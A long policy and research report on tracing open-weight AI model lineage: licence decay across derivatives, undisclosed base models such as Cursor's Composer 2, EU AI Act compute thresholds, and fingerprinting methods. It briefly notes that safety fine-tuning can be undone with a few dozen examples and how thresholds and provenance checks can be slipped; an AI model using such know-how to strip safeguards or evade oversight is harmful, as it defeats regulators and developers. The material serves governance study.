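Some developers publish their weights under licences that forbid certain uses, such as surveillance or writing malware. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines how long these restrictions stay visible. The researchers collected the records of all 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and extracted 1,033,781 links between models and their direct parents from parent fields, tags, descriptions and file-naming habits. They then traced the 133,812 descendants, up to ten steps away, of the 1,916 models that had no parent and whose licences restricted use.

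The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps, so the fitted curve is

share still showing a restriction after *n* steps = 0.5^(*n* / 1.31)

At this rate, 59% of the evidence remains after one step, 20% after three and 2.5% after seven. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and other model families lost evidence at somewhat different rates, but all of them lost most of it. A developer's legal terms may still bind someone seven steps away, but that person has little chance of learning about them from the model's page.

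Xu and colleagues also measured how many descendants were *auditable*, meaning that the public record was good enough to tell which restrictions applied. A model is not auditable if it or any of its ancestors lacks a recognisable licence, or if it merges parents with conflicting terms and nothing on record settles the conflict.

The auditable share is a separate measure from the share that still shows a restriction. If an uploader openly replaces a restrictive licence with a permissive one, the restriction disappears but the model remains auditable because the change is visible. A model with the same restrictions as its parent can still fail the audit if another of its ancestors has no licence.

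The auditable share was 0.38 after one step, 0.26 after six and 0.09 after seven, but in the second to fourth steps it was sometimes above 0.5. The likely reason is that a second-step model exists only if somebody thought a first-step model was worth building on, and such first-step models are probably better documented than the average upload.

The "governance horizon" in the study's title is the first step at which the auditable share falls to 20% or less, which is the seventh. The horizon stays at seven steps with a 10% cut-off and drops to six with a 30% cut-off. With a 40% cut-off it is one step, because the auditable share is already below 40% after the first step. A regulator who needs to audit even half of the models therefore can't rely on their public records after that step.

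Merging accounts for only a small part of the loss. Xu and colleagues examined 3,304 merged models with at least one restricted parent. Where the parents' terms conflicted, 6.6% of merged models carried a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% where all parents were restricted. Adjusting for differences such as the number of parents left a gap of two to three percentage points, though the groups still differed in age. Most descendants became impossible to audit because somebody left out the licence information rather than choosing looser terms.

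### Comparison with software packages

Programmers also build on one another's work, so Xu and colleagues ran a similar analysis on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. They started from packages under the GPL and similar licences, which require anyone who distributes software built on such a package to use the same terms. They scored each dependent package's licence from 0 (permissive) to 1 (as strict as the GPL) and averaged the scores at each step in the chain of dependencies.

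| Steps from the source | Models still showing a restriction (fitted curve) | Average strictness of Python packages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 35% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 12% | 0.30 |
| 5 | 7% | 0.42 |

Python packages lose about as much strictness as models in the first step. After that, the packages level off, while models keep losing restrictions. The fitted half-life for Python is 6.74 steps, but the curve fits the data too poorly (R² of 0.13, against 0.98 for models) for that figure to mean much.

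Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how developers record their sources. A Python package includes a machine-readable list of the packages it needs, and if the list is wrong, the package may not install or run. A fine-tuned model already contains everything it took from its parent, so it works whether or not anyone names the parent. Adapters are the exception among models, which fits this explanation because an adapter needs its parent model to run.

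The comparison is less conclusive than the study implies, because the two systems also differ in their licences and in what the researchers measured. The GPL requires developers to pass on its terms, and programmers have decades of practice and tools for complying with it. The Python analysis also leaves out packages with no identifiable licence, which Xu and colleagues say are rare, whereas missing licences are the main reason models fail the audit.

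*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* makes a more even comparison, since it applies the same test to applications and models. Among items with a permissive label, 74.2% of the applications on GitHub, a code-sharing platform, included both the full licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 3.2% of the models on Hugging Face. This supports the view that software developers keep better records, but suggests that habit matters as well as the technical need to name dependencies.

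### Simulated rules for missing licences

Hugging Face could fill in some of the missing information itself. Xu and colleagues simulated three rules for models without a recognisable licence:

- a model takes the strictest terms that any of its ancestors states;
- a model takes its ancestors' terms only if they all agree;
- a model takes the strictest terms of its ancestors or, if none of them states any, restrictive terms by default.

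They call the third rule "mandatory licence declaration". They varied the level of enforcement, meaning the share of unlicensed models that each rule reached, and ran each case 500 times. The average horizon, in steps, was:

| Rule | 25% enforced | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest ancestor | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 | over 30 |
| Ancestors that agree | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 | over 30 |
| Mandatory declaration | 7.3 | 8.5 | 19.8 | over 30 |

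The first two rules achieve almost nothing at moderate enforcement, partly because they can't help a model whose ancestors state no terms, and every descendant of that model then fails the audit too. Gaps also add up along a lineage, as they do along a gun's chain of records. If the platform has a 75% chance of fixing each of a model's four unlicensed ancestors, it has only a 32% chance of fixing all four, and a single remaining gap makes the model impossible to audit.

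Mandatory declaration does better because it leaves no gap in any model it reaches. But enforcing it on half of the unlicensed models raises the average horizon only from 7 steps to 8.5. Enforcing it on 75% raises the average to nearly 20, though the range is 8 to more than 30 and the study's point estimate is only 9.

The simulation also favors the first two rules because it calculates the horizon only for models descended from one that states a restriction. These models nearly always have some terms to inherit, which probably explains why the inheritance rules also succeed at full enforcement. Those rules would do nothing for a lineage in which nobody had ever stated any terms.

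Under the third rule, the platform would in effect invent terms for a model whose ancestors have none, a drawback that the horizon doesn't measure. Like the serial number that an American dealer puts on an unmarked gun, these default terms would give later investigators something to work with but wouldn't establish what the original maker did or wanted. They would at least give uploaders who prefer looser terms a reason to say so.

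The simulation also selects models for enforcement at random. In practice, Hugging Face would get answers more easily from active companies than from abandoned accounts or people who want to hide a model's parent. Many of the models that a regulator most wants to trace would therefore still be missing information.

### How far the audit reaches

The 133,812 descendants make up about 6% of the repositories that Xu and colleagues collected. The study doesn't directly cover models that people share privately, publish elsewhere or run inside a commercial product, and one snapshot can't show whether record-keeping is improving.

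The links between models also contain errors. Xu and colleagues checked their method on 417 repositories against the judgement of GPT-5, a language model that read the same pages. About 94% of the parents their method reported matched GPT-5's judgement, and it found about 94% of the parents that GPT-5 found. But it also reported a parent for 31% of the repositories that GPT-5 judged to have none. Such errors would make an unrelated model with a permissive licence look like a descendant that had dropped its restrictions, so they probably exaggerate the decay somewhat. Neither GPT-5 nor the method could find a parent that nobody had mentioned. Undeclared descendants are presumably worse documented than declared ones, so missing them understates the decay.

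The software that classified the licences looked for words such as "prohibited" near terms for harmful uses. In a test on 200 common licence texts, it found 81 of the 89 that restricted use and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 111. It may be less accurate on rarer, custom-written licences.

The audit measures only the loss of documentation. A model with an empty page may still have weights that closely resemble its parent's, and fingerprinting can sometimes use that resemblance to identify the parent. The seven-step horizon therefore applies only to an auditor who relies on public records.

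### Licences from training data to finished products

Xu and colleagues left out training data and stopped at the last model in each lineage. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset, through a model trained on it, to an application on GitHub that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence.

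Of the chains that began with an unlicensed dataset, 88.8% led to a model with a definite licence, so someone reading the model's page would assume that the developer had settled the question of rights. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of these cases. ImageNet-1K, a collection of labelled pictures, has no declared licence but reaches 1,709 applications through models trained on it.

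Restrictions rarely survived even when everybody declared a licence. Where the dataset had a permissive licence, the application had one too in 95.1% of cases, but every kind of licence that imposed real obligations survived less than 7% of the time. Permissive terms are a common default and would often match by coincidence, so the high figure doesn't mean that developers were careful. The licence for StarCoder, a model that writes code, forbids certain uses, but 314 of the 321 applications that used the model and declared a licence dropped those terms.

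Only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face name their training data. Jewitt and colleagues studied popular models, so the rest could be better or worse. *Permissive-Washing* found a similar loss of credit. When a model included its licence text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice. For tracing a model's origin, the missing notice matters more than the missing permission because the notice names the earlier developer.

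### Products with an undisclosed base model

Sometimes outsiders discover a parent model that the developer never named. On 17 March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten (2026) announced Rakuten AI 3.0, which it called Japan's largest high-performance AI model. A government programme had paid part of the training cost. Rakuten credited "the best from the open source community" but did not name a model in the announcement or on its Hugging Face page. Within hours, developers opened the model's configuration file and found that the model type listed was DeepSeek's, according to *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

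The field probably survived because software reads it to work out how to load the weights. It is strong evidence of descent but not proof, since a company could use DeepSeek's published design and train its own weights from scratch. For this reason, Chang and colleagues don't accept a shared design as sufficient evidence. In Rakuten's case, the phrase about the open-source community makes training from scratch unlikely.

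The origin of Rakuten's model mattered to some potential customers. KOCPC, a small technology site, noted that Toyota, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and SoftBank had banned their employees from using DeepSeek. A company with such a ban could have adopted the model without realising the ban might apply to it.

In September 2026 the Saudi company HUMAIN released HUMAIN M3. Sultan Alfaifi, who presented the model online, described it as "100% Saudi", according to Huxiu. Commenters noticed that its size, 428 billion parameters with 23 billion active at a time, exactly matched that of MiniMax M3, a Chinese model released three months earlier. Alfaifi then confirmed that HUMAIN had built on it. *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026) reports that the company's own description disclosed the link, placing the model in the "MiniMax-M3 lineage".

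A publisher's nationality is a poor guide to a model's ancestry, even when the documentation is good. Chang and colleagues sorted 46 of the Nemotron models published by NVIDIA, the American chipmaker, by the parent models named in NVIDIA's public documentation. They found that 27 descended from Qwen, a family developed by the Chinese company Alibaba.

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes AI tools for programmers, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning a base model. A developer known as Fynn routed the program's network traffic through his own computer and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The discovery depended on a slip, because Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and quickly blocked it again, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2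 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*.

Cursor confirmed the link within hours, and a co-founder called the omission a mistake. An executive said that Kimi accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model and Cursor's own training for the rest, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported. Composer 2 was not an open-weight model, so outsiders had no weights to examine. If Cursor had given its model a neutral identifier, this test would have revealed nothing. Known cases are therefore likely to involve careless developers, and they don't show how common undisclosed parent models are.

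Cursor's silence also raised a licensing question. Kimi K2.5's licence requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. In *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, the blogger cozypet argued that Moonshot had written the clause for exactly this situation. But Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company. That agreement may have had different terms, so it is unclear whether Cursor broke the licence.

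## Rules that depend on knowing where a model came from

Cursor could name its base model when asked, but many uploaders can't or won't. That makes it hard to tell which laws apply to their models, because several rules depend on who trained the original model and how.

### Compute thresholds in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, mainly through their *providers*. A provider develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. When a developer uploads a model to Hugging Face, the provider is the developer, not the platform.

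Officials can't list every ability that makes a model general-purpose, so they rely on the amount of computation used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

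Developers can estimate their compute before training starts, and the Commission allows them a 30% margin of error. Someone who has only the finished weights is much worse placed. The usual approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. Anyone can count the parameters in a weights file, but the file doesn't record how many tokens the developer used.

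### The one-third rule

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if it significantly changes the model's abilities or risks. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Suppose a company spends 2 × 10²³ FLOP fine-tuning Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the original training, so the one-third threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The company has used less than a tenth of the threshold, so it doesn't become a provider.

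Now suppose the company does the same work on an undocumented file with about 70 billion parameters. The file might be a renamed copy of Llama 3, or it might descend from the 72-billion-parameter model described in *Covenant-72B* (2026). That model was trained on only about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. If the file descends from it, the company would have used more than a third of that compute and become a provider.

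The Commission anticipated that a modifier might not know the parent's compute, for instance because the original provider never disclosed it. If the modifier can't estimate the figure either, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a parent with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other parent. This helps a company that knows which model it has modified, but not one that started from an unnamed file and so doesn't know which threshold applies.

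| Parent | Threshold for becoming a provider (FLOP) | Does 2 × 10²³ FLOP exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Covenant-72B | 1.6 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | Yes |

A cautious company could assume that the lowest threshold applies. This would add little burden, because a modifier's duties cover only its own changes and the data it added. The burden is greater above 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the parent model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the company would have to assess a model whose earlier training it knows nothing about.

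Few modifiers will reach any of these thresholds. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as deliberate, so that most developers can build on existing models without new duties. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. The UK AI Security Institute reports that people can undo safety fine-tuning with a few dozen training examples. Fifty examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP on a 70-billion-parameter model, less than a millionth of the lowest threshold in the table. The person who removed the safeguards would not become a provider, so the original developer would be the only one, and a regulator can't identify that developer without knowing the parent model.

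*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), published by the Commission's research centre, proposes a more direct test that measures how much a model's abilities, or its answers to particular questions, have changed. This would catch a modification that used little compute but had large effects, but the tester needs the parent model for comparison. The legal scholar Hacker and the management scholar Holweg propose a database of models and their modifications, along with joint testing of base and modified models. The database would help with companies that register, but probably not with people who already leave the parent field blank.

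The 2026 changes to the Act seem to have left the thresholds and the one-third rule in place. The list of amendments in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* mentions neither, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 10²³ FLOP as the current figure.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. An implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also lets officials demand access to a model's weights and source code. When an open-weight model's origin is unknown, officials already have the weights, but they have no company that can explain the training, correct a fault or pay a fine.

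### How capable models fall below the thresholds

Even with perfect records, a compute threshold misses capable models that needed little compute. Kembery's Cambridge dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), gave an early account of the problem under the acronym SHADOW, which stands for small models, hidden models that nobody reports, augmented models that gain abilities after training, decentralised processes that use scattered hardware, and open-weight models. Kembery pointed out that developers of models below the EU's threshold mostly judge for themselves whether a model is safe to release.

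Small models have become more capable because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. Kembery cited an estimate that efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold a year, but warned that progress might reach a ceiling. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At the low end, a model that once needed 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 10²⁴ two years later. At the high end, it would need less than 3 × 10²¹, which is below even the threshold for general-purpose models. As the wide range shows, researchers understand the rate poorly, but even the slowest estimate would make a fixed threshold outdated within a few years.

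Meanwhile, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. The Commission can adjust the 10²⁵ threshold, but raising it to spare models that are no longer among the most advanced would also exempt more of the efficient models.

Distillation creates another gap because of how the Commission counts compute. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model on text generated by a larger model that took 5 × 10²⁵. The developer must count its own training and, if the text is private, the compute used to generate it. It doesn't have to count the larger model's training, so the total may stay below the 10²⁵ threshold even though many of the new model's abilities come from a model above it. The Commission also excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic text, because such text "may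 be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data".

A developer who merges two models must count the compute used to train both, so two models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would together exceed the systemic-risk threshold. But if both are light fine-tunes of the same parent, they share nearly all of that compute, and it makes sense to count the shared part once. Calculating the right total therefore requires knowing the models' lineage.

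Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model work longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing threshold rules and found that all of them set thresholds for training compute and none for the compute used to run a model.

Decentralised training was mostly a prospect when Kembery wrote. By March 2026 the Covenant-72B team had trained its model over ordinary internet connections, with participants free to join and leave. To cut traffic, the team compressed the updates that participants exchanged by a factor of more than 146. The model was competitive with models of similar size trained in conventional data centres, though its training compute was only about a twentieth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. *Agora* (2026) describes a system in which no participant holds the complete weights. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute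 Governance?*, estimates that a determined developer could exceed legal thresholds using scattered hardware that falls below proposed registration limits.

The Commission says the coordinator of a joint project is usually the provider. This works for Covenant-72B, whose developers published a report, but would be hard to apply to a project with anonymous organisers.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, argues that thresholds work only if advanced models need large clusters of chips that officials can monitor and models below the threshold are harmless. Both conditions are becoming less true. Thresholds are still a reasonable first screen, because the largest developers are few and easy to find, and the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on its abilities alone. But regulators currently have to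 take developers' word for how much compute they use, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out. Controls on chips might one day provide an independent check.

### Export controls on weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that required export licences for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The department abandoned the rule in May 2025, days before most companies had to comply.

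China proposed its own AI export controls on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft lists 23 AI technologies and covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers.

Both governments had a practical reason for the exemption, since nobody can recall published weights. Controls on closed weights are easier to apply because the exporter knows what it is exporting. But if closed weights leak, someone could fine-tune the model slightly, rename it and upload it among the many derivatives of published models. An official who found it would have to work out which model it came from before knowing whether anyone had broken the law.

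### Licences and bans based on country of origin

Licence terms mostly disappear from the public record within a few generations of derivative models, and even visible terms are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

Licences also matter under the AI Act, which exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk from some documentation duties. A licence doesn't qualify if it limits the model to research or requires an extra licence above a certain number of users, as Llama's does above 700 million monthly users. A qualifying licence may still include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. If someone fine-tunes a Llama model and uploads it under a permissive licence without naming the parent, the new model will seem to qualify for the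 exemption, even though the parent's terms rule it out.

Some buyers, such as the Japanese companies that banned DeepSeek, restrict models by nationality. In the United States, the No Adversarial AI Act, as introduced in June 2025, would have barred federal agencies from using AI developed by companies under the control of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Such a ban is easy to apply to a Chinese company's chatbot but harder to apply to an American company's product built on the Chinese model Qwen, because the buyer has to decide whether the ban covers models derived from banned ones and then find out whether the product uses one.

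Whether a model's lineage matters depends on the reason for the ban. If the worry is that staff will send confidential data to servers in China, a model running on the buyer's own computers avoids the problem, whoever trained it. If the worry is a hidden backdoor or political bias, the model's lineage matters much more than the seller's nationality. If an agency writes only "no Chinese AI" into a contract, its suppliers have to guess which worry it has in mind.

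### Assessing models before release

A regulator can act most easily before a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer still controls every copy and knows the model's history. The UK AI Security Institute's researchers consider it especially important to filter dangerous material, such as information useful for biological weapons, out of the training data. In an experiment with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering was more than ten times as effective as safeguards added after training at resisting attempts to restore harmful abilities.

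Filtering training data suits a setting in which records of a model's origin disappear, because models derived from a filtered model also start without the removed information. However, filters make mistakes, and a user can still give the model dangerous information to work with.

The other measure is a full-access audit, in which testers fine-tune the model themselves to try to bring out its worst behaviour before the developer decides whether to publish the weights. Testers who can only question a model will underestimate what an open-weight version could do after someone modifies it.

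Staged release gives a developer time to correct mistakes. The developer can first offer the model through its own servers, then give the weights to researchers whose identities it has checked, and publish them only if nothing serious goes wrong. Özcan and colleagues would tie each stage to evidence of safety. If a problem emerges after publication, the developer can stop offering downloads and release a safer replacement, which slows the spread of the flawed model but doesn't affect existing copies.

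These measures are mostly voluntary, and Özcan and colleagues note that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A legal duty to assess models would close that gap only in countries that adopted it.

### The dispute over open release

Any limit on publishing weights makes research harder. Researchers with the weights can look inside a model, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments. If they depend on a company's servers, the company can change or withdraw the model halfway through a study. Much of the safety research that supporters of restriction cite, including work on filtering and on how safeguards fail, needs models that researchers can modify.

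Open weights also give smaller companies an alternative to a few large suppliers, and let hospitals and law firms keep confidential data on their own machines. Özcan and colleagues report that GitHub hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, 98% more than in 2023, with many new contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. They found little direct research on the economic benefits, so they infer those benefits from studies of open-source software.

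Supporters argue that openness makes models safer too, because thousands of people can look for faults that a company might miss or hide. The comparison with open-source software holds only in part, because nobody can read 70 billion weights line by line as a programmer reads code. A software project can also send a repair to its known users, while people running an undocumented derivative of a model may never hear of the fault. Still, outsiders can test a published model in ways that a closed model's owner can forbid.

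Supporters of open weights object mainly that the evidence of added harm from them is weak. That harm should be measured against what the same person could do with a search engine, a closed model or an open model already on their computer. In July 2024 the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, concluded that the evidence didn't justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead. Özcan and colleagues, who favour more caution, agree that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse.

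Those who favour restriction reply that a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out. Barnett adds that although training a leading model may take 10,000 chips or more, a few are enough to run it, and the weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte. If an open model proved capable of causing a catastrophe, governments would have to watch even small groups of chips. Harm from open models may also be undercounted, because investigators cannot attribute an attack to an open release if they cannot identify the model behind it.

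The NTIA's conclusion is more than two years old and concerned much weaker models. Its reasoning still applies to most open releases, which add little to what people can already download. But that reasoning doesn't help with the first open model to have a new dangerous ability, because there can be no record of misuse before that model exists. Mandatory assessment therefore makes most sense for models more capable than the best open ones, which would exempt the great majority of releases.

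### Platforms, monitoring and hardening

Hosting platforms could collect information that uploaders leave out. The UK AI Security Institute thinks the main obstacle to using model-tracing methods is getting platforms to adopt them. A platform could require uploaders to name the parent model, and it could keep their contact details and compare new files with models known to be dangerous. The Commission's guidelines place no such duty on a platform that only hosts someone else's model. A duty on platforms would reach only the models people bring to them, just as the American rule that gun dealers must mark unmarked weapons reaches only the guns brought to dealers. Strict requirements could also push some uploaders to file-sharing sites.

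Regulators can also monitor the whole population of models, as space agencies do with small debris. Suppose officials test a random 1,000 of the 2.1 million public repositories that Xu and colleagues counted, and 20 of the models will help with a dangerous task. That suggests about 42,000 such models on the platform, with a 95% range of roughly 24,000 to 60,000. Repeating the test every few months would show whether the problem is growing, without tracing individual models. Sampling in proportion to downloads would be better, because a popular model can do more harm than thousands that nobody uses.

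Hardening means protecting the likely targets of misuse, much as engineers shield spacecraft. Software companies can fix flaws faster, laboratories that make DNA to order can screen requests, and banks can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. These defences work whether an attacker used an open model, a closed one or none. But they cost money and take time, and a hospital with old equipment may be unable to install fixes quickly. Defenders can also use open models to search their own systems for flaws, a benefit that tighter limits on release would reduce.

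## Identifying a model's parent by fingerprinting

Regulators could apply many of these rules to an undocumented model if they could identify its parent by testing the model itself. Researchers try to do this by *fingerprinting*, or looking for traits that a model shares with its relatives but not with unrelated models. *Natural* fingerprints arise from ordinary training, so testers can look for them in any model. *Planted* fingerprints are secret behaviors that a developer trains into a model before publishing it.

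In both cases the tester calculates a score and compares it with a cut-off, ideally one based on the scores of unrelated models. For natural fingerprints, the score is usually the same whichever of the two models the tester starts from. A high score therefore suggests that the models are related but doesn't show which is the parent, or whether both descend from a third. Testers need release dates or other records to determine this.

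### Comparing weights

A tester who can download both models can compare their weights directly. Developers start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights even if their designs are identical. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. The standard measure is *cosine similarity*. For two matching lists of weights, *a* and *b*, it is

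similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares. Identical lists score 1 and unrelated lists score close to 0. For lists of a million random numbers, chance would produce scores with a standard deviation of only about 0.001.

In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found an average similarity of 0.034 across 588 pairs of unrelated models and 0.906 across 84 related pairs. With a cut-off of 0.5, direct comparison produced no false matches and missed seven related pairs.

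The method fails when a developer changes the weights a lot or alters the model's shape. Vicuna, made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 on 370 million tokens, still scored 0.999 against its parent. Code Llama, which Meta trained on another 500 billion tokens, scored 0.53. Versions of Llama 2 that researchers pruned by removing whole sections scored 0.02 to 0.03, about the same as unrelated models.

Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit first compares two models' configuration files. If these are inconclusive, it calculates five scores from the weights. Two describe the numbers that represent words inside the model, one covers the small layers that keep signals within a normal range, one tracks how the size of the weights varies through the model, and one compares sampled weights directly. The kit averages the scores and reports a match at 0.70 or above. Cisco leaves out the tokenizer, which splits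 text into tokens, because unrelated developers often use the same one.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related pairs of models and 56 unrelated pairs. Based on the error rates in Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, the kit missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers. Such changes could explain the missed pairs, but they don't obviously explain a match between unrelated models.

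### Nvidia's Nemotron models

Nvidia publishes the parents of its Nemotron models, so researchers can check fingerprints against known answers. Chang and colleagues tested Cisco's five weight scores this way, along with software from VAIL that gives a model fixed inputs and analyses the scores the model assigns to possible next tokens. For each Nemotron model, they took the 15 most similar models out of 184 with Cisco's scores and the 100 most similar out of 1,159 with VAIL's, and counted how many belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family.

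| Nemotron models descended from | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia's own models | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order. When the researchers randomly shuffled the group labels 100,000 times, an equally strong ordering appeared once with VAIL's scores and never with Cisco's.

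The results are much weaker for individual models. With Cisco's scores, the Qwen share of a model's neighbours ranged from 7% to 33%, both for models descended from Qwen and for those descended from Nvidia's own models. With VAIL's scores, at least one descendant of Qwen had no Qwen neighbours. An investigator could not reliably infer a single Nemotron model's origin from its neighbours. Comparing the model directly with a suspected parent might work better, but the study did not test that.

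VAIL's scores also placed Nvidia's own models closer to Qwen than chance would predict. Nvidia used Qwen models to generate some training data, so Nvidia's models may have learned to behave like Qwen without inheriting its weights. The researchers could not tell whether this or differences between the catalogues explained the result. In a summary of the study, Cisco calls similarity "evidence, not causal proof". To establish descent, Cisco requires official documentation, verification of the model files or an authoritative outside analysis.

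### Comparing internal activations

Testers can also run both models on the same prompts and compare their *activations*, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. This still requires access to the weights, but the models can differ in size and shape. The usual calculation, *centred kernel alignment*, measures whether prompts that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. It gives a score from 0 to 1, and some developers of these tests treat 0.5 or more as a match.

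Tang and colleagues found two problems with this approach. First, with 200 prompts and 8,192 activations for each, two sets of random noise scored 0.976. A corrected formula reduced this to 0.001. Second, models that different developers trained separately still resemble one another after the correction. Pairs of seven unrelated models scored between 0.61 and 0.80, with an average of 0.69. The same designs with random weights averaged 0.46, so training accounts for much of the resemblance. One Qwen model scored higher against an unrelated Qwen model (0.685) than against its own chat version (0.674).

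The team then tested several methods on 56 models from seven families, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. At a cut-off of 0.5, three activation methods found every related pair but also wrongly matched 100%, 98% and 71% of the unrelated pairs. The best of the three gave related pairs an average score of 0.988 and unrelated pairs 0.751, so a higher cut-off would probably have removed many of the false matches.

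Tang and colleagues' own method compares *trajectories*, or how the activations change from layer to layer. For each prompt and layer, it measures how much the layer changed the activations relative to their size, how that change differs from the previous layer's, and how far the activations have moved from their starting point. It then compares the two models' measurements by cosine similarity. At the same cut-off, this method classified all 770 pairs correctly, with an average similarity of 0.887 for related pairs and 0.248 for unrelated ones. The models had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and the team notes that other designs need further testing.

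Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, instead used the way models refuse harmful requests. They ran each model on about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, subtracted one set's average activations from the other's, and averaged the result over the middle layers to get a list of numbers called the *refusal vector*. Using these vectors, they matched all 76 popular derivatives they tested to the correct one of six parent families.

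That test was easier than a real investigation, because the right answer was always among the six. To handle models from unknown families, Xu and Sheng suggest rejecting any match below 0.2. They base this threshold on eight separately trained models, which scored close to zero against one another but form only 28 pairs. The method also depends on safety training, so it probably works poorly on models that never learned to refuse. Similarity to the original fell to about 0.5 in two variants whose safety training had been undone. This was still far above the level for unrelated models, so investigators could treat the drop as a sign that someone had tampered with the safeguards.

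### Querying a model from outside

When a company offers a model only through its own servers, testers can study only its outputs. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares two models using 250 short unfinished prompts such as "The capital of France is". For each prompt, it lists each model's 20 most likely next tokens, then divides the number of tokens that appear on both lists by the number that appear on at least one. Two lists with eight tokens in common would score 8/32, or 0.25. The fingerprint is the average of these scores over all the prompts.

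The main scores come from activations near the end of the model, which an outsider can't see. But the final outputs distinguished model families at least as well, and still worked fairly well with only five tokens per prompt. If a company doesn't disclose the likeliest tokens, testers have to run each prompt many times and count the answers.

The team compared 32 models whose relationships their developers had documented.

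| Relationship | Pairs | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separately trained weights | 3 | 0.48 |
| Parent and a heavily retrained derivative | 3 | 0.39 |
| Same family, different size | 36 | 0.38 |
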